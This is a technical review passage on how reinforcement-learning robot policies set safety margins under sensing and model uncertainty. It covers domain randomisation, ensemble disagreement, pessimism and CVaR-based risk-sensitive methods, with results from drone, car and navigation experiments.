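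*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested this on 14 tasks simple enough to have a known best strategy. Ten were prediction tasks. The other four resembled choosing between two slot machines whose unknown payouts were redrawn for every run of 20 steps. A player has to try both machines to learn which is better, but loses money by playing the worse one. When the payouts are simply win or lose, the best strategy needs only a count of wins and losses on each machine. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the best strategies. The researchers could also map the networks' memory closely onto the best strategy's internal record, which suggests that the networks tracked the information this strategy needs. The reverse mapping was less accurate, probably because the networks also stored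 details that the best strategy doesn't use, such as the order of past results.

None of these tasks involved a safety margin, but the same reasoning applies to one. A tabletop robot trained this way should begin each run with a margin suited to the full range of lenses it trained with, then adjust it as it infers the current σ from its readings. Mikulik and colleagues caution that the result depends on the network being able to represent the best strategy and on training reaching it, and that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

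Memory did not reliably help in the maze. When Wisniewski and colleagues added it to PPO, the policy failed to learn from lidar. With the camera, PPO with memory was the only one of four methods that did not improve on 3-metre blackout zones after training with them. DreamerV3, which combines memory with a learned model of its surroundings, did best in those zones and improved from 73 to 81 percent.

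Even a perfectly trained policy is limited by the conditions it was trained on. Suppose the robot has learned that σ is always either 1 or 4 cm, and the lens then gets so dirty that σ is 8 cm. However much the readings vary, the robot can only conclude that σ is 4 cm and keep a margin of 12.1 cm. It then falls on about 6.5 percent of stops, at an average cost of 77. A margin of 22.4 cm would have reduced the cost to 25.

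Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe this as neutrality to ambiguity, meaning that the policy acts in a new situation as if it knew the probabilities. They illustrate it with a choice between two boxes of marbles. The first box has a known average payoff of zero, and the second contains blue marbles whose payoffs are unknown. A Bayes-optimal agent that assumes each blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or 1 has no preference between the boxes. Someone wary of unknown payoffs would choose the first box.

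### Whether varied training makes policies too cautious

Robotics researchers often train in a simulator that varies friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise, because they cannot reproduce the real robot exactly. They call this domain randomisation. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the aim as finding the policy π that solves

maximise E[J(π; ξ)]

where ξ stands for the simulated conditions, J is the total reward under those conditions, and E is the average over the range the designer chose. The common complaint is that a policy trained over a wide range becomes too cautious everywhere. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) makes this charge, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that such a policy may prefer actions that are safe across the whole range, even on a robot that matches the standard model exactly.

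Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured this with racing drones on a figure-eight course with seven gates. They trained policies in simulators that varied the drone's physical properties by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. These results are for the larger of two drones, which has a 5-inch frame size. Each real flight lasted 12 seconds.

| Variation in training | Simulated speed | Simulated crashes | Real speed | Gates passed in a real flight |
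|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3 m/s | 2.0% | failed | 8–13 |
| 10% | 10.5 m/s | 1.5% | 8.7 m/s | 46–47 |
| 20% | 10.0 m/s | 0.3% | 8.1 m/s | 48–49 |
| 30% | 8.0 m/s | 0.1% | 7.0 m/s | 41–42 |

More variation made the drone slower and less likely to crash in simulation. But the policy trained without variation could not fly the real course, so some of this caution was necessary. The policy trained at 30 percent variation was slower than it needed to be on this drone, since those trained at 10 and 20 percent also completed their flights and passed more gates.

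The policies could not adapt because they received only the drone's current state. Ferede and colleagues added past states, past actions and even the drone's true physical properties to the input, but found no clear improvement. As with Grabowsky's signal, useful information did not guarantee a better policy. They suggest that longer training might be necessary.

Varying a drone's properties over a wider range in training does not always make the policy fly more slowly. Ferede and colleagues also trained a general policy to fly both drones, varying most properties by far more than 30 percent. It flew the larger drone at 7.8 m/s, faster than the policy trained at 30 percent. This may be because the general training kept the four motors fairly similar to each other, while the 30 percent training could make one motor much stronger than its neighbour, which is harder to correct for.

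Other recent measurements are mixed:

- In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid robot's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 m/s with a moderate range, 0.27 with a wide one and 0.35 with a narrow one. Too little variation did more harm than too much.
- *GzDRL* (2026) trained a drone to balance a pole while its mass and motor response varied by up to 10 percent. The policy earned slightly less during training than one trained without variation, 398 against 428, but 643 against 440 in 1,000 varied tests.
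- In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the policy trained without variation was slightly slower in simulation, the reverse of the usual complaint, and the real robot fell immediately when using it.
- *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths of range. Wider ranges lowered performance for several combinations of task and algorithm, and the best width depended on both.

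Most of these studies measured speed, reward or tracking error, so they don't directly show whether a policy kept more distance from danger. Lower reward may also mean that the policy learned less well, as may have happened in Wisniewski's maze.

Theory gives some reason to doubt that variation alone causes excessive caution. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, in linear-quadratic problems, training over a well-chosen range of conditions (domain randomisation) improves with more data at the best possible rate. It proves a weaker guarantee for robust control, which designs for the worst case in the range, and conjectures that the guarantee is weaker because robust control is conservative. Domain randomisation aims for the best average performance, so a rare condition should influence the policy only in proportion to how likely it is and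 how much it harms performance. But if a wide range includes many conditions that never occur in reality, the policy will still sacrifice some performance to protect against them.

The usual advice is therefore to measure the real robot first and vary only what remains uncertain. *PrivilegedDreamer* instead trains the policy to infer the hidden conditions as it acts. This works only if the conditions stay the same long enough to infer, and *Physical AI* advises changing each one in simulation about as often as it changes in reality. If a lens gets dirty over several hours but the simulator redraws σ at every step, the policy can't use past readings to estimate the next σ, so even with a perfect memory it can learn only a single safety margin.

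## Caution towards unfamiliar situations and errors in the learned model

Varying a simulator prepares a policy only for the conditions that its designer thought to include. Ordinary training doesn't reward caution outside those conditions, because it raises the average reward only over situations that occur in training. Suppose a car learns to drive only on dry roads. A policy that would slow down on snow and one that would keep its speed earn the same reward in training, so training can't favour the careful one. The car's behaviour on its first snowy road then depends on how its network happens to extrapolate. This is an error in the learned model rather than in perception, since the camera may show the snow perfectly.

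### Ignorance as a form of partial observability

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map that shows the right enclosure, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo. With enough practice in a fixed set of zoos, the robot learns to read all their maps correctly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but training gave it no reason to do so.

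The map hides nothing. The robot is only unsure how to read it, and Ghosh and colleagues treat that uncertainty as hidden information. They imagine that each run in a new situation begins with a random draw of a world M from all the worlds that fit the training experience D, and that the agent can't observe which one it is in. They call this an epistemic POMDP, short for partially observable Markov decision process. If the probabilities assigned to the worlds are right, the reward to expect from a policy π in a new situation is

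J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

where J_M(π) is the policy's total reward in world M. An agent that has to generalise is therefore in a similar position to a car in fog, even if its sensors are perfect.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under this kind of uncertainty may take actions that are not the best in any of the possible worlds. A safety margin is an example, since the tabletop robot would keep none if it had the edge's exact position.

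Standard reinforcement learning can completely fail to account for an agent's uncertainty in unfamiliar situations. In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) learned one answer per picture. When that answer was wrong for a new picture, the agent repeated it at every step.

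Suppose a picture is 80 percent likely to be a shirt and 20 percent likely to be a coat, given the evidence. An agent that guesses "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2 points on average. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which means guessing "shirt" twice as often as "coat". It loses 0.8 points on average. An agent that always guesses "shirt" loses a point at every step in one run out of five.

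Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method, LEEP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combination of all four. On new levels of four video games, LEEP beat PPO in three and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels finished below the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline. But these results measure reward, not caution. The combined policy also keeps any action that at least one of the four favours, which isn't an especially cautious rule.

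### Slowing down where networks disagree

An agent cannot consider every world that fits its experience. A common approximation is an ensemble, a set of networks trained the same way but from different random starting weights, and often on different random samples of the data. The networks give nearly the same answer where data are plentiful but can disagree where data are scarce, so designers use the spread of their answers as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

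Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used this spread to make robots slow down. Each network takes a camera image and a planned series of movements, and outputs a score f. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability of collision. The planner uses a deliberately raised probability,

P = L(mean(f) + λ·SD(f))

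where SD(f) is the standard deviation of the scores and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. The planner then multiplies P by a penalty that grows with the square of the robot's speed.

For example, suppose the mean score is −3, which alone gives a 4.7 percent chance of collision. The robot's target speed is 1.6 metres a second, and the penalty for going slower is the square of the shortfall. The penalty for a collision is four times the square of the robot's speed. If P doesn't depend on speed, the best speeds are as follows.

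| λ | Networks nearly agree (SD = 0.5) | Networks disagree (SD = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| 1 | 1.23 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| 2 | 1.08 m/s | 0.41 m/s |

With λ at zero, the robot ignores disagreement between the networks. A larger λ makes it slow down more where they disagree, so the designer's choice of λ largely determines how the safety margin changes with disagreement.

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that learned to fly past a single obstacle. Without the penalty, the drone came close to its target speed but crashed at high speed while learning. With it, the crashes were slower, though too large a λ also made the final flights slow. To check whether disagreement mattered, rather than just slowness in general, the researchers replaced SD(f) with a constant. Three small constants made training no safer, and a large one made it safer but left the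 drone very slow. Raising the collision penalty also failed to make training safer. The method evidently made training safer by slowing the drone in the right places.

The results on real robots were more modest. A real drone trained with λ = 2 crashed less, especially at high speed, but flew more slowly by the end. A model car had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres a second and drove about as fast as before, but the researchers ran only two experiments per setting.

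A robot that learns this way still has to crash in order to learn about crashes. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, moved that stage into a simulator. Their method, CARL, trains an ensemble on many versions of a task, such as steering cars of various widths around a corner. It then controls a version outside that range, such as a car twice as wide as the widest in training. One variant gives each plan A the score

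R(A) − λ·g(A)

where R(A) is the predicted reward. The penalty g(A) is based on the share of networks that predict a catastrophe, such as touching the edge of the road, added up over the steps of the plan.

With the widest car, this variant was the only method tested that could complete the turn, but it did slightly worse than ordinary planning within the training range. Zhang and colleagues ran the same trained networks with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the car drove more slowly and took a wider turn, so the caution came from the planning rule, though the rule relied on what the networks had learned about catastrophes.

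### Pessimism and its hand-set weight

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past behaviour, such as driving logs, without letting it try anything for itself. This makes Q-learning's habit of choosing overestimated actions more dangerous, because the agent can't discover its mistake by acting on it. A common remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of an action where the estimate is uncertain. With an ensemble of value estimates Q_i, one version is

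Q_low(s, a) = mean(Q_i(s, a)) − λ·SD(Q_i(s, a))

Suppose a delivery robot's records contain many wide passes around a pillar and only a few close ones. The networks' estimates average 10 for a wide pass, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 12 for a close pass, with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting λ standard deviations from each average gives 9.75 for the wide pass and 10.5 for the close pass at λ = 0.5, so the robot passes close. At λ = 1 the results are 9.5 and 9, so it passes wide. The robot switches from close to wide passes at λ = 0.8.

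This weight serves a similar purpose to a partial factor in a design code, which is also based on a multiple of a standard deviation. But code writers derive that multiple from a target reliability and take the standard deviation from data on the material. Kahn and colleagues let the user choose λ, and their formula doesn't link a value of 1 or 2 to an acceptable chance of failure.

The standard deviation is also less trustworthy, because it measures how much the networks differ, not how wrong they are. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves this for a simple case, linear models with more weights than data points, where the spread of the predictions is proportional to the size of the random starting weights. Doubling that size doubles the disagreement on an unfamiliar input, although the models have learned the same amount. The same λ would then subtract twice as much. A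 designer could correct for this by fitting λ to measured failures after training.

### Learning which action is safe

The methods so far penalise something that the designer already regards as dangerous, such as a collision at speed. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, asked whether an agent could find out for itself which actions are cautious. They set four tasks in which the cautious action is progressively harder to identify:

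- **Asking for help.** The agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it and nothing for a mistake. An eleventh action, asking for help, always earns 0.25.
- **Smaller bets.** There is no help. Naming digit a correctly earns a + 1 points, and naming it wrongly loses (a + 2)/9, so higher digits are riskier answers.
- **Help that is sometimes available.** Asking earns a little when a signal in the input shows that help is available, and otherwise loses more than most mistakes.
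- **Driving.** A car on a grid earns points for distance and loses points for hitting obstacles, more at higher speed. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches beside the road. In the test, they also appear on the road.

In the first three tasks, the researchers trained on digits and then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. They used an ensemble of 2,000 networks, each trained to predict rewards. A procedure called k-of-N then built a policy in rounds. In each round, it drew N networks, found the k that predicted the lowest reward for the current policy, and used their predictions to improve the policy.

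Suppose ten of 20 networks predict 0.9 points for calling a shoe a "7", and the other ten predict 0. The average is 0.45, so an ordinary agent answers "7". The 1-of-20 policy is optimized for the worst network, so it asks for help, which earns a certain 0.25.

The table shows how often agents asked for help. The researchers built the robust policy in two ways, for the whole set of new images at once and for one image at a time.

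| | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, one network | about 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, all images together | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, one image at a time | 89% | 68% |

On new digits, the robust policies still named 96 to 99 percent correctly and asked for help at most 2 percent of the time. Most of the letters for which the agent didn't ask for help, such as "o" and "s", look like digits. In the driving task, ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed past the new obstacles. The more robust policies drove more slowly and hit fewer of them.

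Part of this caution was learned. The algorithm had no built-in information that asking for help was safe, so the networks had to learn from the data that it always gave the same reward. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1 percent of the digits, the robust policies were no more cautious on new kinds of image than the ordinary ones. With 10 percent of the digits, the robust policies were again more cautious.

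But the aversion to uncertain rewards came from the designers, who chose k and N. In the second task, if all ten digits are equally likely, every answer has the same expected reward of −0.1, so an agent that maximises its average reward has no reason to prefer the smaller bets. The robust policies preferred them because their objective counts bad cases more heavily. With the same networks, the rate of requests for help was either 29 or 89 percent, depending only on whether the procedure looked for the worst case over all the images or for each one. Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn that robustness produces caution only when the ensemble is uncertain about the right things.

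The method also computed a fresh policy for the new situation and assumed that the agent knew exactly how its actions would change that situation. The paper opens with the example of a car driving in snow for the first time. The method can't yet handle this example, because snow changes how a car moves.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) applied the idea to a simulated robot that waters plants and receives feedback in only half of a room. A single reward network wrongly generalized from ordinary plants to cacti, which were absent from its training data, and the robot watered both about equally often. In a second experiment, the robot had feedback on plants and cacti but then encountered new kinds of plant. With one network, it watered one new kind about four times per run. With a 1-of-10 policy built from 500 networks, it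 watered that kind about a fifth as often and familiar plants slightly more.

The milder 5-of-10 policy cut watering for that plant almost as much, so requiring more robustness made little difference. The experiment also can't show whether the reduction was the right size, because the researchers didn't define whether the new plants needed water.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Networks in an ensemble usually share a design and learn from much the same data, so they can make the same mistake. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that disagreement between networks does not directly compare a new input with the training inputs. Only testing can show whether disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs.

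*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* reports an extreme failure of network disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, in a small artificial problem. The correct answer depended on a hidden coin toss, and the available data contained no information about its result. The uncertainty from not knowing the result therefore stayed at 0.368 on the paper's scale, while disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The networks weren't overconfident, because training had pushed them all towards even odds, the correct prediction when the result is unknown. But a robot that slowed down only when its networks disagreed would have had no warning of the remaining uncertainty.

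*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar pattern with more realistic data. It tested ensembles of networks that process linked data. The networks' predictions stayed close together even when the inputs shifted away from the training data and the errors grew. On those inputs, the ensemble improved a standard measure of prediction quality by less than 3 percent.

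Ensembles remain one of the better options for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls them the de facto gold standard and cites several independent comparisons in which they detected such inputs better than the alternatives, though their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. These measurements all concern predictions, so they don't show how much safety margin a robot would lose when the networks agree but are wrong. Kahn and colleagues' comparison with a constant penalty is more direct evidence that disagreement between networks can guide a robot, but it involved one obstacle in a simulator.

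Disagreement among the networks is also a poor guide to some sensing errors. If fog hides the car ahead, the camera image may look much like a familiar image of an empty road, and the networks could all agree that the way is clear.

### What a network does far from its data

Even a single network can become cautious on unfamiliar inputs, depending on what it learned to predict. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often moves towards a constant. That constant is close to the best single answer for someone who can't see the input at all:

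f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ Loss(f, y_i)

where y_1 to y_N are the correct answers in the training data. With a squared-error loss, for example, f* is their average. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text. The researchers trace it to the network's later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so fixed terms that don't depend on the input dominate the output.

Whether the constant is safe depends on the task. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible label of a picture. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one −4, and declining to answer 0. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. An agent whose predictions move towards that constant declines to answer, since 0 is better than −3.5, and this agent did so more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier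 trained on the same pictures never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

By this reasoning, the ordinary agent in *Learning to Be Cautious* should also have asked for help, because its constant would be about 0.1 for each digit and 0.25 for help. Yet it asked for help with only about 2 percent of the clothing pictures. The penalty for mistakes may explain the difference. When a mistake loses 4 points, declining is better unless the agent is at least 80 percent sure of a label, so a small move towards the constant is enough to make it decline. The ordinary agent loses nothing for a mistake, so it has to be less than 25 percent sure of every digit before it asks for help.

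If a network outputs an action directly, the constant its output moves towards may be unsafe. Suppose a network learns by squared error to copy the tabletop robot's best margins, 3.5 cm for a clean lens and 12.1 cm for a dirty one, from equal numbers of examples. Its constant is the average, 7.8 cm. If the lens became so dirty that σ reached 8 cm and the output moved to that constant, the robot would fall on about one stop in six. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning and multistep reinforcement learning to future work.

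The pattern also has exceptions. Images altered to fool a network moved its output away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age. Its estimates rose as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs moved the estimates towards the constant, so two faults in the same camera could push a policy in different directions. A designer who wants a safe default therefore has to test it against each kind of fault, or provide a separate fallback, such as a legged robot's ability to walk without its cameras.

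## Reinforcement learning that weighs bad outcomes more heavily

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return (the total reward of a run), so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives bad runs extra weight in the objective. Whether the safety margin then responds to sensing error depends on what the policy has learned about its possible returns.

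### Three risk-sensitive objectives

Suppose the delivery robot again earns 10 points for passing a pillar at a wide distance and 12 for passing close, but now crashes on only 0.5 percent of close passes. A crash still subtracts 200 points, so a close pass that ends in a crash scores −188. The close pass earns 11 points on average, so ordinary training favours it.

The most common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst given fraction of runs:

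CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α]

Here R is the return, α is the risk level, and q_α is the cutoff return for the worst fraction α of runs. With 1,000 close passes and α = 0.05, the worst 50 runs are five crashes with a return of −188 each and 45 normal passes with a return of 12 each. The average return over these 50 runs is −8.

| Runs averaged | Wide pass | Close pass |
|---|---|---|
| All (α = 1) | 10 | 11 |
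| Worst half (α = 0.5) | 10 | 10 |
| Worst quarter (α = 0.25) | 10 | 8 |
| Worst 5% (α = 0.05) | 10 | −8 |

The robot prefers the close pass above α = 0.5 and the wide pass below it.

Exponential utility is an older objective. For a cost Z, Xu, Gao and He (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give it as

(1/k)·log E[exp(kZ)] ≈ E[Z] + (k/2)·Var(Z)

where k sets the aversion to risk and the approximation holds when k is small. If cost is the negative of return, the close pass is worth 10.3 points at k = 0.005 and 8.9 at k = 0.01, so the choice reverses here too.

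Under exponential utility, the best linear-quadratic controller depends on the amount of noise, as it does under the risk limits of Tsiamis and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues note that if k is too large, the objective is infinite for every policy. For the robot that must stop on a painted line, this happens once 2kσ² reaches 1, which at k = 0.01 means σ = 7.1 cm. From that point on, good and bad aims score the same. A value of k that works with a clean lens may therefore fail with a very dirty one.

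A robust objective instead selects the policy with the highest average return in the worst of a set of possible models. If the designer knows only that the chance of a crash is between 0.5 and 2 percent, the robot plans for 2 percent. At that risk, the close pass counts as only 8 points, so the robot passes wide.

### Learning the spread of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, which a policy can use to calculate CVaR. Q-learning estimates only the average return, which is not enough. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, the implicit quantile network. It takes a situation, an action and a fraction τ, and outputs the return that a fraction τ of runs should fall below.

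Training penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. For τ = 0.05, a return below the estimate lowers it 19 times as strongly as a return above raises it, so the estimate settles where about 5 percent of returns lie below it. As in Q-learning, each target combines the reward just received with estimates for the next situation. To act at risk level α, the policy averages the network's outputs for each action over τ between 0 and α, then takes the action with the highest average.

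### CVaR as protection against model error

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that CVaR is also a robust objective. Imagine an adversary who changes the model's probabilities to make the average return as low as possible. At step t, the adversary multiplies the probability of what happens next by δ_t, subject to a limit over the whole run:

δ_1 · δ_2 · … · δ_T ≤ 1/α

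The worst average the adversary can produce equals the CVaR at level α. At α = 0.25, for example, the adversary can make a crash up to four times as likely. That raises the delivery robot's chance of a crash from 0.5 to 2 percent and lowers the average for a close pass to 8, as in the table.

The limit applies to the run as a whole, so the adversary can double the chance of bad luck at two steps but not at every step. The adversary can only multiply probabilities already in the model, so if black ice has a probability of zero there, its probability stays at zero at any positive risk level. The proof therefore covers misjudged probabilities but not dangers missing from the model.

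Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid with 80 obstacles, where 5 percent of moves went in a random direction. They planned routes on an accurate map, then shifted each obstacle by one square with probability one half. The ordinary policy failed in more than 120 of 400 runs. A policy with α = 0.11 failed in five, and the cost of its successful routes was only about 4 percent higher.

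Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover these map errors, because a shifted obstacle makes a collision possible where the model gave it zero probability. The policy still handled them because distance that protects against random moves also protects against misplaced obstacles. But α and the random moves determined that distance, so a worse map would not have increased it.

### When the margin responds to sensing error

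For the tabletop robot, CVaR has a simple effect. As long as falls are rarer than α, all of them are among the worst runs, and the CVaR of the cost is

m + (L/α)·Φ(−m/σ)

This is the original expected cost with the penalty for a fall divided by α. At α = 0.05, a fall counts 20 times as heavily, so the best margins are as follows.

| | Clean lens (σ = 1 cm) | Dirty lens (σ = 4 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 3.5 cm | 12.1 cm |
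| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 4.2 cm | 15.6 cm |
| CVaR, α = 0.05, lens condition undetectable | 14.9 cm | 14.9 cm |

CVaR makes the margin larger whether or not the policy receives a signal of lens quality. It also makes the margin more responsive to σ if the policy has that signal. Without the signal, the margin doesn't respond to σ at all, because risk aversion can't replace missing information about the sensor.

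Weighing bad outcomes more heavily also cannot make up for conditions missing from training. If the lens gets so dirty that σ reaches 8 cm, a robot trained only on the first two conditions might keep its 15.6 cm margin. It would then fall on 2.6 percent of stops, compared with 6.5 percent at the ordinary margin of 12.1 cm, but the best margin under the same objective would be 29.7 cm.

CVaR also can't help a delivery robot that has not yet crashed on a close pass. All its recorded returns for that action are 12, so the CVaR is 12 at every risk level, and even a very risk-averse robot passes close.

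This happens because the learned spread of outcomes describes chance in the environment but not the agent's ignorance. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that treating this spread as uncertainty about the average can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. The spread may widen on unfamiliar inputs, but according to *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it then mixes chance with ignorance, so it is a poor measure of chance alone.

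Some methods address ignorance directly. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies risk aversion to uncertainty about the model, and *DRL-ORA* (2023) adjusts the risk level during operation based on estimated ignorance. *RACER* (2024), a method for learning to drive fast, combines a distributional network with an ensemble. The rationale is that ignorance contributes more than chance to catastrophic failures during training, when the robot hasn't yet learned which actions lead to a crash.

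### Worst Cases Policy Gradients

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019), from Apple, was an early application to driving. It trains a policy that takes the risk level as an input, so a user can change that level after training. A second network estimates the mean and variance of the return, and the method calculates CVaR from these by assuming that the return is normally distributed. The simulated car had to turn left across traffic or merge onto a highway while other drivers yielded, ignored it or accelerated.

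The researchers then made the traffic faster or denser than in training. On left turns, policies at levels 0.02 and 0.1 completed every test without a collision, while the policy at level 1 collided in 15 to 26 percent of tests. The pattern was different for merging. The ranges below cover six traffic settings with 100 trials each.

| Risk level when merging | Collisions | Successful merges |
|---|---|---|
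| 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| 0.1 | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| 1.0 | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG, an ordinary algorithm | 1–5% | 95–99% |

The policy at risk level 0.02 merged successfully every time in the traffic it had trained on but almost never merged in the new traffic, so it became far too cautious there. The paper describes success rates as staying high, which is true of the left turns but not of merging at low risk levels.

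Tang and colleagues tried simply raising the collision penalty from 50 points to 1,000, but the resulting policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

The experiment doesn't test sensing error, because the car received the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Its risk levels are also hard to interpret, because the paper's printed formula for CVaR differs from the standard one. For a normal distribution, CVaR lies φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α standard deviations below the mean, which is 2.4 at α = 0.02. The printed formula subtracts φ(α)/Φ(α) standard deviations, which is 0.8 at the same α. If the code used the printed formula, the policy labelled 0.02 averaged over about the worst half of returns.

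### Recent results on robots

More risk aversion can also cause more crashes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a boat with an 11-beam sonar and currents it couldn't observe. They trained an implicit quantile network with the ordinary objective, then lowered the risk level only at deployment. The table gives results for the easiest of three settings.

| Risk level | Reached goal | Collided or left the area | Time per successful trip |
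|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 7.3% | 35 s |
| 0.75 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 35 s |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 45.3% | 69 s |
| 0.25 | 30.7% | 68.0% | 83 s |

Tang and colleagues had explained in 2019 why this shortcut should fail. The returns are learned on the assumption that the policy will act in its original, risk-neutral way after the next step. A boat that chooses cautiously at every step follows a different policy, so the predicted returns are wrong for it.

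Zhang and colleagues' own method varies how the network weighs good and bad returns during training. In use, it applies the worst-case weighting within a fixed distance of equal weights. In the hardest setting, the boat reached its goal in 86.7 percent of runs, against 73.3 percent for the ordinary version. Most of the gain came from the new training, which reached 82.7 percent even with equal weights. On a simulated indoor drone, the method's success rate was 84.3 percent, against 70.2 percent for the older network at its best fixed risk level, but its collision rate was slightly higher, at 7.0 percent against 6.2.

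Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, tie the margin explicitly to uncertainty. Their simulated robot crosses a 12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles. A network proposes a movement, a risk level for each nearby obstacle and an extra distance to keep. A safety layer then finds the closest movement that satisfies

μ − (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α)·σ ≥ 0

where μ is the mean of a quantity that must stay positive for safety, and σ is its standard deviation given the obstacle's unpredictable motion. The multiple of σ is 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 2.1 at α = 0.05. At a fixed risk level, the required reserve grows in proportion to σ, much as in a design code.

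The robot collided in 2.6 percent of runs with the full method, compared with 7.6 percent when the risk levels were fixed, 14.0 percent when the extra distance was fixed instead, and 19.6 percent without the safety layer. It is unclear how much the full method slows the robot, because the paper lists its average trip as 6.9 seconds in one table and 14.4 in another. The simulator supplied the true noise values, and the researchers did not vary them, so the tests don't show how the robot would respond to noise that it had to estimate.

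In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) argue that any risk level chosen in advance is likely to be wrong for an unknown environment. They train several walking policies at different risk levels, and a selection algorithm tries them in the new environment and settles on the one that earns the most reward. On a real four-legged robot, the algorithm found the best policy within two minutes. This method adapts the robot's caution to the terrain without measuring sensing error, but the robot may have to stumble before it adapts.

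*TravSUITE* (2026) uses a simpler rule for an off-road vehicle. The vehicle becomes more cautious when it is moving fast and takes more risks when it is making little progress. Because the rule depends only on speed, a vehicle that had slowed down in fog could take more risks.

### Why training at low risk levels is difficult

When the risk level is low, the standard method has little data to learn from. With α = 0.05 and 400 runs per training step, it learns from the worst 20 and discards the rest. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) showed that the method can also miss good strategies, a problem the paper calls "blindness to success".

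One experiment used a maze with a short route, where a guard is present in 20 percent of runs and deducts 32 points on average, and a longer route without a guard. The short route has the better average score, but the long route has the better CVaR at α = 0.05. At times during training, the agent took the long route in up to half of its runs. It learned only from the worst 5 percent of runs, which never included any of these. In most training steps, the worst runs all reached neither the guard nor the goal and scored −32, so the algorithm had no differences in score to learn from.

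Greenberg and colleagues start training at α = 1 and lower it gradually, while making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator. In a driving game, a car had to follow an erratic lead car that it saw with a 0.7-second delay. The standard CVaR method kept too much distance, and the ordinary method had rare accidents. The new method avoided those accidents while keeping a more moderate distance, and its average penalty in the worst 1 percent of runs was 28 percent lower. The method works only if the designer can control some of the training conditions.

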